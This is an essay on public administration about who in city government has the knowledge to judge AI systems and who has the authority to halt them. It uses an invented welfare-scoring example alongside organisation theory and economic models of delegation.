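# The gap between technical competence and decision authority over AI systems in public organisations

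## Who knows and who decides in a public organisation

Public organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank cases, read camera images, sort calls and answer questions. The people who can judge whether such a system works are often not the people with the right to switch it off. One name for this problem is the "competence-authority gap", though nobody has measured it. The problem is older than AI. In 1961 Victor Thompson, an American who studied bureaucracy, described a growing imbalance between ability and authority.

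In Westmere, an invented city used here as an example, the welfare office receives 2,000 benefit claims a month and has the staff to check 100 of them closely. The office bought software from a vendor (an outside company that supplies or runs a system under contract). The software gives each claim a risk score, which is a number used to rank people or cases for checking or help. Caseworkers check the 100 claims with the highest scores.

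After some months, a caseworker notices that people who work part-time for several employers often appear in the top 100, and that most of their claims are correct. She tells the office's data scientist, who reviews one month's checks. Caseworkers found errors in six of the 60 claims from people with several employers (10 per cent) and in 14 of the other 40 (35 per cent). It is less clear whether the score helps to find errors among people with several employers. If about 10 per cent of all their claims contain errors, choosing among them at random would work just as well. To find out, the data scientist needs caseworkers to check a random sample of that group's claims, whatever their scores. He cannot order this, because the director decides how caseworkers spend their time.

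The director instead sees that checks now find 20 errors per 100 claims, up from 12 before the software arrived. She has the authority to stop the system but sees no reason to.

Several other people have some control over the software. Their titles vary from place to place. An alderman in many European cities is the politician in charge of a field such as welfare, and a city manager is an unelected official who runs the administration from day to day.

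| Who | What they usually know | What they may do to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Residents' complaints, the budget line | Vote money and rules; in some cities, refuse the contract |
| Mayor or alderman | The political promise behind the system, the director's reports | Tell the director to halt it |
| City manager | Budgets and staffing across departments | Order a halt, usually on the director's advice |
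| Department director | Backlogs, targets, errors found | Keep, narrow or halt it |
| Head of IT | Security, links to other software | Cut the connection, normally on the director's order |
| Data scientist | Error rates, likely causes of failure | Test, warn, recommend |
| Procurement officer | Price, term and exit clauses | Enforce the contract or prepare a new tender |
| Caseworker | What happens to claimants | Set aside the score on one claim |
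| Vendor | Design, training data, known faults | Change or withdraw the software, within the contract |

Cities divide these powers differently. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees, most in technology roles, from seven US cities. Only some of the cities sent every contract to the council for approval. In one, any employee who wanted new software first had to request a review by the IT department, while in another the police and the schools could buy without consulting IT at all. The cities also differed in whether reviewers could block a purchase. An IT director whose city had made its AI review binding turned a system down after the vendor called basic information about its performance proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere could not do this, and many purchases went ahead although the vendors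 had failed to meet the city's own standards. The sample leans towards large cities, and small ones are probably worse placed because they have fewer technical staff.

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide that comes with an office. Westmere's director has it over the scoring software, and the alderman has it over the director. Real authority is effective control over a decision, and it often lies with whoever holds the information. If the director signs whatever the data scientist puts in front of her, the data scientist has the real authority.

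Technical competence is the ability to judge how an AI system works, how well it performs and how it fails. An organisation can have the figures and still lack this competence. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department would ask vendors for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, and then not know whether the answer was good. Operational knowledge is what caseworkers, dispatchers and other users learn about a system's effects by working with it. Westmere's caseworker found the fault first, though she may not know how the vendor trained the model. Her knowledge is incomplete, however, because claims with low scores never reach her desk.

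Understanding the system also requires legal knowledge. A city lawyer or privacy officer can say whether the office may use someone's job history for this purpose, what reasons it must give a claimant, and how the contract can end. An accurate score can still be unlawful, and a good data scientist may miss that. The knowledge needed to understand the system is therefore usually spread across several people, who may never have met.

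Most of the office-holders near the top of the table are generalists, chosen for breadth, management or a political mandate. The city employs the data scientist and the lawyer for their specialist knowledge. Specialists raise concerns with generalists by escalation, which means that staff pass a concern up the hierarchy until it reaches someone who has the authority to act on it.

The vendor may be the only party that understands the product in any depth. Five of the seven cities in Johnson and colleagues' study could not build their own AI systems. Vendors often refused them access to models and training data, and some would not break down accuracy by demographic group, roughly the figure that Westmere's data scientist had to work out by hand. Even a city that hires a very able specialist may therefore have nobody on staff who can judge the system it has bought.

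### What a halt takes

Halting a system means suspending or withdrawing it while it is in use. Overriding one of its outputs is a much smaller act, because when the caseworker sets aside one claimant's score, the software still ranks the other 1,999 claims as before. The usual term "human oversight" covers both, since it means an arrangement in which a person monitors an AI system and may disregard its output or stop it. Westmere's caseworker can override a score but cannot halt the system. If someone counts the overrides, a long run of them might be good evidence for a halt.

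Someone with the authority to stop an AI system must decide to do so, but rules on AI can be vague about who that is. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats stopping as more an institutional matter than a technical one, and the European Union's AI Act illustrates the point. Article 14(4)(e) requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and Article 26(5) requires the organisation using such a system to suspend it when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The caseworker and the director could not tell from these provisions which of them should act, or on what evidence.

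The contract has to let the organisation stop using the system, or at least not make stopping ruinously expensive. Westmere can ignore the scores tomorrow and still owe the vendor for three more years. Cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had to sign contracts before they could use the systems at all, and several employees came to regret terms they had agreed to before any harm appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract covered a maximum of five support calls. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a flat rule that cities should not buy systems they cannot inspect, audit or re-commission, because such contracts undermine democratic accountability. This rule would help with future purchases but does little for contracts already in force.

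There must also be a technical way to switch the AI off. This is sometimes easy. One city that was uneasy about Zoom's AI notetaker stopped paying for Zoom. But six of the 19 employees described trouble disabling AI features that vendors had added to software their cities depended on. In Westmere, the head of IT could turn off the scores in minutes, but if the claims software cannot open a file without a score, doing so would also stop the benefits.

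The last requirement is another way to deliver the service. Perez compares stopping AI with shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut it down in sequence. The danger is smaller in a welfare office, but 2,000 claims will still arrive next month and somebody must choose which 100 to check. Random selection would do for a while. If the office used to rely on experienced staff to pick doubtful claims and has since let them go, it cannot return to the old method.

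Perez also tried to find out what is usually missing when an AI system is not stopped. Two language models from rival companies independently coded some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and 1,213 remained after he removed those in which AI was incidental. Nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of these, though a stop was possible at least in principle in every incident. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but absent. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority, and 126 lacked technology that someone would have had to build. His example from public administration is COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its inaccuracy and racial skew were on record and before the courts, yet no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it.

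Those proportions deserve some caution. The two models agreed in only about 60 per cent of cases on whether a stop was feasible, before Perez's procedure resolved the differences. He also classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which inflates the figure of 506. The incidents come from companies as well as public bodies. The proportions make it plausible that the authority to stop an AI system is missing more often than the technical means to do so, but they don't show how often that is the case in a city hall.

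### What cities run in 2026

Westmere's software is a familiar kind, but cities use many others, and few publish a list of them. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) names New York as one of the exceptions, with 86 reported tools in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. These figures need context because the city's own list, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), includes Google Translate and a video editor alongside facial recognition, and more agencies reported tools than in any earlier year.

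New York's child-welfare agency uses risk scores that its own staff developed. One model ranks open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child. Reviewers can take on about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and they take the highest-ranked. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. This may keep the scores from influencing their judgement, but it also makes it hard for them to notice the sort of pattern that Westmere's caseworker noticed. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026), a comparison of 30 government deployments, finds that American states use scores to decide who gets a benefit more often than cities do. City systems there tend to be part of everyday urban processes. A city like Westmere in the United States might therefore have to ask its state government to halt a benefit-scoring system.

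New York uses Fusus for camera analysis, one of those everyday processes. It alerts staff when, for instance, a person or vehicle enters a restricted area. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation lists Fusus's training data as proprietary to the vendor, an entry that recurs throughout the document.

Emergency centres use AI to sort calls. In New Orleans, the tool takes a 911 call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*). With these limits, operators still handle every other call and could take over the tool's calls if it were halted, though the queue would be longer. Anoka County in Minnesota is testing an AI call taker on its non-emergency line (Firehouse, *AI Assistants Erica or Eric to Answer Non-emergency Calls in Anoka County*). Seattle's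 fire department began by using AI only to check completed calls (The Seattle Times, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls*).

Chatbots for residents are spreading too. In *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*, Quinlan (2026) describes cities connecting them to map data so they can answer questions about places. A city can take a chatbot offline fairly easily if the telephone line and web pages behind it still exist.

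General-purpose assistants are harder to place in the table. Staff at New York's youth department use ChatGPT to shorten captions and simplify text, and several city offices use Microsoft Copilot. Such tools are often free or cheap enough to escape review. An IT director told Johnson and colleagues that below a certain price he had little oversight, or even knowledge, of what departments bought. It is unclear who should decide to stop using a system that nobody decided to introduce.

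### Two rival views

The separation between technical knowledge and formal authority can be defended as proper in a democracy, where specialists advise and accountable generalists decide. Voters can remove Westmere's alderman, but an unelected data scientist who could shut down a welfare system on his own judgement would hold a power that no voter gave him. Knowing how the model works also does not settle whether to keep a score that finds more errors overall but sends people with several jobs through needless checks, because that is a question about fairness and public money. This argument seems right about who should have the last word, but it depends on advice reaching the person with formal authority in a form she can use, which has not happened in Westmere.

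The other rival view holds that leaders mostly know enough but lack the will to act, because a halt costs money, brings back the backlog and amounts to admitting a mistake, while carrying on has no immediate consequences for the director. Having both authority and knowledge does not guarantee action. Perez recounts how, at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. They were bystanders rather than office-holders, but his incident data show something similar. In 340 of the 972 cases in which no stop occurred, a stop was available and nobody used it.

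That figure cannot settle the matter, because the 340 would include both leaders who never understood the danger and leaders who understood it and ignored it. Telling them apart requires knowing what warnings arrived, when, and who read them. If leaders lack the will to act, better briefings and training for officials should change little. In Westmere, one would need to establish whether the data scientist's 10 per cent figure ever reached the director, and what she did about it the following week.

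## Organisation theory on expertise and authority

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German sociologist, wrote the account of bureaucracy that most later theories extend or attack. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise his model as a hierarchy of professional public servants who follow rules and are appointed on merit. Weber thought such a body would outperform every other form of administration. Westmere's troubles would not have surprised him, though, because he was much less sure that political leaders could control it.

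### The amateur and the trained official

Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, compared the political master of trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert, whether that master was a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums. Ministers were amateurs almost by design, since governments seldom required them to have the educational certificates that officials needed. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued furious decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

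Officials also protect their advantage. Weber called the "office secret" an invention of bureaucracy and argued that officials prefer a poorly informed parliament, so they resist its attempts to gather its own expert knowledge. An absolute monarch is worse off than a constitutional one because he learns only what his officials tell him, whereas a constitutional king can check their reports against public criticism. An alderman in Westmere who reads only the director's reports is in much the same position as the absolute monarch, and residents' complaints to the council may be the best corrective.

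Organisations that depend on experts are not necessarily ruled by them. Weber pointed out that slave economies depended on slaves, who had no power. A ruler can easily replace an awkward official when others are waiting for promotion, and only officials with private means can comfortably risk losing their posts. The data scientist in Westmere's welfare office may be the only person there who can interpret the model's error rates, but he still depends on his salary.

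Weber thought officials had superior knowledge except in business matters, where private firms know more than the state. He reasoned that a miscalculation can ruin a firm, while an error in official statistics does the responsible official no harm, and that firms can keep secrets in their books more safely than governments can in their files. This exception is especially relevant to software bought from vendors. Johnson and colleagues found that some vendors refused to show American cities their models and training data. Those vendors had the same kind of advantage over the cities' own specialists.

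Many rulers kept standing councils of experts, who wrote position papers, argued and voted before the ruler approved or rejected the result. This let a ruler use one expert to check another without mastering the subject himself. Westmere's director could do something similar by asking the city lawyer and an outside statistician to comment on the data scientist's figures. The councils were slow, though, and Weber thought they disappeared once rulers cared more about quick, unified decisions than about thorough preparation.

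### Authority from office and authority from knowledge

Weber's officials hold their posts because they are competent, and he described bureaucratic administration as control by means of knowledge. In this account, the people with the right to decide are also able to judge. Talcott Parsons (1947), in a footnote to his introduction to Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, objected that Weber had conflated competence with the right to decide.

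Parsons, an American sociologist, used a physician and a company treasurer to distinguish expertise from authority. A physician in private practice cannot force patients to do anything, but they follow his "orders" because they believe he has knowledge they lack and will use it for their benefit. The treasurer may sign cheques for very large sums, though nobody supposes that she is better at signing cheques than the bank clerk who cashes them. Her power comes from a legally defined office, and a less able successor would have it too. Merton (1957) likewise wrote in *Social Theory and Social Structure* that authority "inheres in the office and not in the particular person".

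Westmere's director is in the treasurer's position. The data scientist is closer to the physician, except that his patient outranks him.

Parsons conceded that people in high office are usually more able in some respect than those below them. But he doubted that an executive's ability is of the same kind as a doctor's or an engineer's, though he found the difference hard to pin down. He also noticed that professionals who work inside large organisations tend to form what he called a "company of equals", with little formal rank among them, as in universities and the professional staffs of hospitals. A city's data team may well work like this internally, but it still has to deal with a department that does not.

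Alvin Gouldner reached a similar view by studying a gypsum mine and factory in the United States. According to *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996), he called Weber's bureaucracy "Janus-faced" because people in it obey both because discipline requires it and because they think a rule is the best known way of reaching some goal. Gouldner sorted rules by whose interests they served. Safety rules served managers and workers alike. Other rules let one side punish the other, and some were "mock" rules that both sides ignored, such as the no-smoking rules of the 1950s. A written right to stop an AI system could easily become a mock rule if managers never expect anyone to use it and staff know this.

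Whether Weber made the mistake is disputed. *Bureaucracy and democracy* (2009), a critical reading of Gouldner's book, argues that Gouldner contradicted Weber because he relied on a mistranslation and poorly understood the concept of bureaucracy. The distinction is useful either way, because some officials cannot do the work they supervise.

A more damaging objection is that formal authority and knowledge often go together. The sociologist Charles Perrow called Parsons's footnote "possibly the most important in the history of organizational theory", because it led a generation of scholars to expect professionals and hierarchies to clash. *Professionalism between the authority of expertise* (2018) questions that expectation with fieldwork in a Danish university hospital, where doctors often passed medical expertise to one another through the hierarchy, with clear duties at each level. One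 hospital cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that organisations can avoid the gap when senior people rise through the same craft as the juniors they direct, as chief physicians usually do. Very few directors of welfare, by contrast, have built or tested a statistical model.

### Thompson on ability and the right to decide

Weber's amateur was a monarch or parliamentarian outside the administration. Victor Thompson's *Modern Organization* (1961) explains how senior officials had also become amateurs by the middle of the twentieth century. Thompson starts by dividing specialisation into two kinds. An organisation can split a job into small repetitive tasks, which makes the workers easy to replace. It can also employ people who have trained for years in one field. Such people are hard to replace and supervise, and organisations need more of them, in more fields, as science and technology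 advance. A manager of a lawyer, an engineer and a statistician cannot learn all three professions, so her staff become better able to judge their work than she is.

Superiors keep the right to decide even when technical ability moves elsewhere. Thompson described the superior's role as largely a bundle of rights, including the rights to approve or veto, to expect obedience and deference, and to control what subordinates communicate outside the unit. In his view, these rights descend from much older ideas of the chief, and hierarchy also makes the superior answerable for whatever the unit does. Technology changes faster than a culture's idea of what a boss may do, so the gap between ability and authority grows. A *Journal of Politics* review, reprinted by the bookseller Powell's, summarised the result: superiors lost the ability to command "in one field after another" but kept the right to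 do so.

The second edition, *Modern Organization* (1977), covers the consequences in chapters on conflict, ideology, "dramaturgy" and "bureaupathology". Conflict arises partly because people disagree about who really needs whom. Specialists depend on each other for technical reasons, as when a data scientist needs caseworkers to check claims before he can measure a model's errors. They also depend on superiors for permission, and Thompson thought the hierarchy itself had created much of this dependence. In Westmere, the data scientist needs the director's consent to a random sample, though there is no statistical reason for it.

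The superior answers for results that depend on people whose work she cannot judge. Thompson thought this made many superiors anxious, and that their anxiety caused much of the behaviour the public dislikes in bureaucrats. Daily Times' *Modern organization*, a newspaper summary of the book, lists symptoms including excessive aloofness, resistance to change, insistence on the rights of office and a growing focus on whatever can be counted. A superior can also rely on ideology, meaning beliefs that justify her position, or on dramaturgy, Thompson's term for managing the impression she makes. Specialists also defend their roles, in their own ways.

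The drift towards counting is easy to recognise in Westmere. A director who cannot assess a model can still read "20 errors per 100 claims, up from 12" and repeat the figure to the alderman. The figure is true, but she would find it reassuring whether or not the score treats people with several employers sensibly.

Thompson's account complicates the view that leaders know enough but lack the will to act. Suppose the data scientist recommends a halt and the director refuses. An observer could not tell from the refusal alone whether she is protecting her budget or is unable to distinguish a serious warning from a specialist's fussiness and unwilling to admit it. In the second case, her reluctance comes from her lack of knowledge.

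*Administrative Science Quarterly*, in a review that Powell's also reprints, called Thompson's book a plea for giving specialists more influence and admired its "vast and skillfully selected array of documentation". Selected documents can show that a pattern exists, but not how often it occurs or whether it is getting worse. Thompson's claim that the gap is growing rests on the relative speed of technological and cultural change, which he did not measure. His argument fits AI rather well, because a department can acquire a new model in months while the director's job description stays the same for years.

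In *The Coming of the New Organization*, Drucker predicted that organisations would come to consist largely of specialists who direct their own work. That would close the gap by moving authority down to the people with technical competence. His prediction seems to describe a consultancy better than a welfare office, where the law gives decisions about benefits to particular officials.

### Line managers and advisory staff

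Many organisations have placed specialists in staff units that study problems and advise, separate from the line managers who issue orders and answer for results. This arrangement is supposed to let managers use expert knowledge without dividing command.

Much of the vocabulary came from armies, but their most admired example, the Prussian General Staff, worked differently. It trained officers in a common military theory and then sent them out to command, so the officer on the spot had both the knowledge and the right to act. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff* credits this method with solving a problem that had overwhelmed Napoleon, whose armies had become too large for one man to direct, and reports that every major nation copied it after Prussia defeated France. Few city governments have anything equivalent. Their data scientists and line managers do not share the same training, and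 a city that let each specialist halt systems on their own judgement could end up with several incompatible policies.

In civilian offices the division between advice and command tends to blur. *Staffs set up a hierarchy within a hierarchy* (Acquisition Talk, 2019) excerpts an organisation text which argues that a staff has no reason to exist if managers never accept its recommendations. When a manager does accept them, "the legal authority is his, but the judgment is that of the staff", and the claim that staff only advise becomes hard to defend. Managers notice this and resist, so a director might reject good advice about a model because taking it would show how much she depends on the adviser.

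"Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers" (1950), by the American sociologist Melville Dalton, examines the position of advisers, or staff officers, in three industrial plants. Staff officers were ambitious and had to keep proving that their units were useful. They also needed line managers' approval to reach the higher staff posts. An adviser in that position has a reason to propose improvements that managers will welcome and to soften news that embarrasses them. City halls differ greatly from 1940s factories, but a data scientist would face a similar incentive if his next promotion depended on the director whose favourite system he was testing.

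### The British dispute over generalists

Britain debated this division more openly than most countries because its civil service had adopted it as a principle. The Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854 recommended recruitment by open examination and separated intellectual from routine work. Over the following century, the top of the service filled with generalists, often graduates in classics or history, who moved between departments every few years. Engineers, scientists and lawyers worked in separate classes with their own grades.

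Edward Bridges, then head of the civil service, gave the best-known defence of generalists in *Portrait of a Profession* (1950). He argued that an official who has held several very different jobs learns to find the points that decide a disputed question, even when he knows little about the subject as a whole. Westmere's director would benefit from this skill. She can ask what the errors look like among people with several employers without knowing how the model works. But somebody has to answer her accurately, and she has to be able to tell if the answer is evasive.

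Critics thought the British civil service used its administrators' general skills as an excuse for their lack of expertise. "The Apotheosis of the Dilettante" (1959), by the economist Thomas Balogh, attacked the senior civil service, and in 1966 Harold Wilson's government appointed a committee under Lord Fulton. The Fulton Report (1968) found that the service was still based on the philosophy of the amateur, and criticised it for often denying scientists, engineers and other specialists the responsibility and authority they ought to have.

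The committee traced this to the structure of the work. Departments often kept administrators and specialists in parallel hierarchies and reserved policy and money for the administrators. An engineer could advise on a project for years without controlling its budget, and papers had to pass between the two hierarchies before anyone could act. Fulton wanted mixed teams under a single head, who could be an administrator or a specialist. The report also proposed to abolish the classes, make administrators specialise in either economic or social fields, found a training college, and give preference to recruits with relevant degrees. It aimed to bring ability and authority together by promoting specialists and educating generalists.

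Wilson accepted much of this at once. A new Civil Service Department opened in 1968 and a Civil Service College in 1970, and in the early 1970s the government merged the grades at the very top so that specialists could formally compete for the same posts. But it rejected the preference for relevant degrees and never abolished classes throughout the service, which Fulton had wanted. Margaret Thatcher's government closed the department in 1981. Norman Crowther-Hunt, a member of the committee, and the journalist Peter Kellner argued in *The Civil Servants* (1980) that senior generalists had blocked the reforms they disliked.

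Crowther-Hunt was defending his own report, and one member of the committee, Lord Simey, had thought its criticism of the service unfair from the start. Still, the outcome is a reason to expect less from reforms that only change titles. Opening a post to specialists does not mean specialists will get it, or that whoever is appointed will understand the particular system. The same doubt applies to today's proposals to give digital leaders seats on executive boards.

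### From caseworkers to software designers

Fulton's specialists advised on subjects such as roads, aircraft and weapons. Once offices began to automate their decisions, specialists gained more direct influence over how the state treats people. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples.

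Bovens and Zouridis began with street-level bureaucrats, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for officials such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who make policy in practice because they decide how general rules apply to the person in front of them. In the first of their three stages, an official handling student grants read a paper file and used judgement. In the second, which they called the screen-level bureaucracy, the official filled in electronic forms and the software guided or limited the decision. In the third, the system-level bureaucracy, software decided ordinary cases by itself. For example, a camera recorded a speeding car, a computer found the owner, and the system issued a fine without any official considering the case. The remaining staff designed and managed the systems or answered questions from the public.

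Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who turned legislation into software. A statute may refer to a student who lives away from home without covering every possible living arrangement. A caseworker could once have decided an unusual case on its merits, but a programmer has to settle it in advance, for everyone, and may not realise that she is making policy. Bovens and Zouridis worried that safeguards built around individual decisions would miss these choices, and they wanted offices to publish the decision rules in their software so that citizens could challenge them.

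Westmere is roughly at the second stage, since caseworkers still examine claims and can set aside a score. But the vendor's designers have already decided a good deal. If they trained the model to predict any error at all, a five-euro mistake counts the same as a 5,000-euro one. That choice affects whose claims caseworkers open, and neither the council nor the director is likely to have discussed it.

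Thompson's account is compatible with that of Bovens and Zouridis because the two concern different powers. Thompson held that specialists have the ability but lack the authority, while Bovens and Zouridis found specialists exercising more power over citizens than caseworkers ever had. Designers shape the rules before a system starts, and the director decides whether it continues. A designer who later discovers a serious fault can propose a correction, and may be able to make it, but usually has no right to suspend the service. In the terms of the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, designers can have real authority over the rules while the director keeps formal authority over whether to stop the system.

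Timing makes the division worse, because designers have the most influence before launch, when nobody has yet seen what the system does to claimants. By the time a caseworker notices a pattern, the designers may have moved to another project, or may work for a vendor that charges for every change. The caseworker still has her operational knowledge, but she has lost much of the discretion that once let her use it to correct such problems quietly, case by case.

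Thompson's account therefore needs two amendments. First, ability has moved to vendors outside the hierarchy as well as to staff lower down in it, and a director can require vendors to explain themselves only if the contract says so. Second, directors have less authority than they appear to, because a director who approves rules she cannot read is leaving others to decide most of their content.

The Dutch systems applied rules that people had written, whereas Westmere's score comes from a model that learned from past claims. Perhaps nobody decided that people with several employers deserved more checks, and the pattern followed from the designers' choice of data and target. The designers have less control over the model than the Dutch programmers had over their systems, and they may be as surprised as the caseworker by what it does. Finding out then requires tests on real claims, for which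 the director would have to provide her caseworkers' time.

### The case for generalist authority

None of this shows that specialists should be able to halt systems, and there is a serious case that they should not. The British political theorist Harold Laski set out much of that case in "The Limitations of the Expert" (1931). Laski wanted governments to consult experts at every stage, but he denied that their judgement should be final, because expertise "sacrifices the insight of common sense to intensity of experience". He argued that experts tend to distrust ideas from outside their own circle and to see a question only from within their subject, and that they mistake knowing the facts for knowing what to do about them. Somebody also has to weigh one specialism against another, and whoever does so is no longer acting as a specialist.

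The last of these habits matters most when deciding whether to halt the system. In the month that Westmere's data scientist reviewed, caseworkers made 100 checks and found 20 errors. Of the 80 needless checks, 54 fell on people with several employers. Before the software arrived, 100 checks found 12 errors. Returning to the old method would therefore mean about eight fewer errors found each month and about eight more needless checks, possibly spread more evenly across claimants. The data scientist can supply these figures and say how uncertain they are. His training does not equip him to decide how many missed errors a fairer spread is worth, or whether a check is a minor nuisance or a humiliation. Those are value judgements, and people who disagree about them can vote for different aldermen.

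Specialists also have interests. A data scientist may be slow to admit a system's faults if he helped to choose it, or quick to find them if he opposed it. A generalist with no professional stake in the system can sometimes judge disputes about it more fairly. The generalist also sees problems that the data scientist does not, such as the backlog that halting the system would create in another department.

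The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer disagreed about how to hold officials responsible. In "Public Policy and the Nature of Administrative Responsibility" (1940), Friedrich argued that modern government had become too technical for politicians to supervise in detail. He thought a responsible official answers to technical knowledge as well as to popular feeling, and that fellow specialists can judge whether an official has ignored the knowledge of their field better than a parliament usually can. Finer replied in "Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government" (1941) that this left officials to judge their own conduct. For him, responsibility meant answering to someone who could correct or dismiss you, and elected representatives should direct public servants "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible".

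An official with excellent professional standards can still impose a policy that the public does not want, and his colleagues' approval does not remedy that. Finer seems right to insist on correction from outside the profession, but his argument requires more knowledge from politicians than it may first appear to. An alderman cannot direct a system in minute detail if she does not know that it sends one group of claimants through needless checks. If nobody tells her, the data scientist or the vendor in effect decides for her, which is what Finer feared. Friedrich's standard helps because it treats an official who suppresses a known fault as irresponsible, even when no politician has asked about it.

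The case for generalist authority therefore justifies only one part of the gap. The person who decides whether to keep using a scoring system need not be the person who understands it best, provided that she has consulted that person and can follow the answer. The case does not justify a director's ignorance of her own system's failures, contracts that keep a model secret from the city that pays for it, or the situation Perez found in many of his incidents, where no institution, elected or not, had the authority to stop the system.

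It also does not explain why the data scientist needs permission to find out whether the score works. Testing a random sample of claims does not settle any question of fairness or commit the city to anything. The director has a legitimate say in the size of the sample, because testing takes caseworkers' time and exposes some claimants to checks they would otherwise have escaped. But if she can refuse to allow any sample, she can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence for a halt.

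Emergencies are harder. If a software update scrambled the claims data and made the scores meaningless overnight, few people would defend waiting three weeks for the alderman. Yet even a short suspension can delay payments, so letting the data scientist order one gives him some power over a choice of value. The alderman could make most of that choice beforehand by specifying which faults justify a suspension, how long it may last and what replaces the scores meanwhile. The data scientist would then only have to judge whether one of those faults had occurred, which he is trained to do.

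## Formal models of who decides and who is informed

Westmere's alderman would give up some control if she let the data scientist suspend the scoring software in an emergency, but the decision would be faster and better informed. Economists have built mathematical models of this trade-off between a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who works for the principal but may want something different. The models help separate the reasons why a sensible official might ignore a good warning, though they don't measure how often officials do so.

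### Checking, effort and delegation

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an agent who can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows which projects are good. Each can spend effort on finding out, and learns either everything or nothing. Some projects are so bad that a person who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick one blindly.

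In Westmere, the projects might be different ways to repair the scoring software. With probability E the director learns which repairs are good, and with probability e the data scientist does. Her favourite repair is worth B to her, and his is worth b to him. Their favourites may differ, perhaps because he would like a repair that is interesting to build. If he gets his favourite, she receives on average a fraction α of B, and if she gets hers, he receives on average a fraction β of b. The closer α and β are to 1, the more their interests agree. The effort of learning reduces her payoff by gₚ(E) and his by gₐ(e), and each further increase in the probability of learning reduces the payoff by more than the last.

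When the director has formal authority, their expected payoffs are:

Director: uₚ = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − gₚ(E)

Data scientist: uₐ = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − gₐ(e)

The director is informed with probability E, and then picks her own favourite whatever he recommends. The probability that only he is informed is (1 − E)·e, and in that case he has real authority. She approves his proposal because it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice might be much worse. If neither is informed, nothing changes, and the scores in Westmere continue as before.

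The data scientist chooses how hard to work. A little more effort raises his expected benefit at the rate (1 − E)·b and his costs at the rate gₐ′(e), so he stops where the two are equal:

(1 − E)·b = gₐ′(e)

If the director checks more closely, E rises, the left side falls, and he works less, because his findings matter only when she has not reached her own. Her equivalent condition is (1 − αe)·B = gₚ′(E), so she checks less when he works harder or when she trusts him more.

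Aghion and Tirole explain that supervision improves behaviour when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. The agent in their model has to discover something that nobody knows yet, so supervision need not have the same effect. That task is closer to the job of a data scientist investigating why a score fails.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose B is 100, α is 0.9, and the data scientist's costs are b·e²/2, which makes his effort e equal to 1 − E. The director's own knowledge comes from experience and takes no effort to acquire. If she has a 20 per cent chance of knowing the answer, he has an 80 per cent chance, and her expected payoff is 77.6. If her chance rises to 50 per cent, his falls to 50 per cent and her payoff drops to 72.5. But if α is only 0.5, the same change raises her payoff from 52 to 62.5, because she can no longer rely on him to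 propose what she wants.

Under delegation, the data scientist has formal authority and chooses his favourite whenever he is informed. The director's suggestion counts only when he has learned nothing:

Director: uₚ = e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B − gₚ(E)

Data scientist: uₐ = e·b + (1 − e)·E·β·b − gₐ(e)

His condition becomes (1 − βE)·b = gₐ′(e), and he works harder because she cannot overrule him. In the example, with E at 20 per cent and β at 0.5, his chance of learning the answer rises from 80 to 90 per cent. If α is 0.9, delegation gives the director 83 instead of 77.6, but if α is 0.5, it gives her 47 instead of 52. She does better by delegating in this example once α exceeds about 0.69.

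Aghion and Tirole expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the agent, that they trust the agent to make, and that are too new for them to know much about. The decision to stop a benefits system fits these conditions poorly. The technology is new to the director, which favours delegation, but the decision matters a great deal to her.

Staff can also gain real authority without any formal change. A director who supervises too many systems checks each one less, and an urgent decision leaves her little time to investigate, so in both cases she is more likely to approve what her staff propose. In an intermediate arrangement, the agent may act without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision, but she loses something by doing so and will therefore reverse it only if a lot is at stake. A data scientist's power to suspend a system until the alderman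 decides would work roughly this way.

The director's willingness to approve his proposals depends on the model's assumption that an uninformed principal expects to gain something from whatever the agent proposes. But a proposal to halt the system might be wrong, and a needless halt could leave her worse off than doing nothing, so she has to decide how far to believe him.

### Advice from someone with different aims

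Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows the truth, can say anything without penalty, and wants a somewhat different decision from the person he advises. They proved that he will report only the range in which the truth lies, and that his advice is more informative when the two people's preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem about these ranges still holds.

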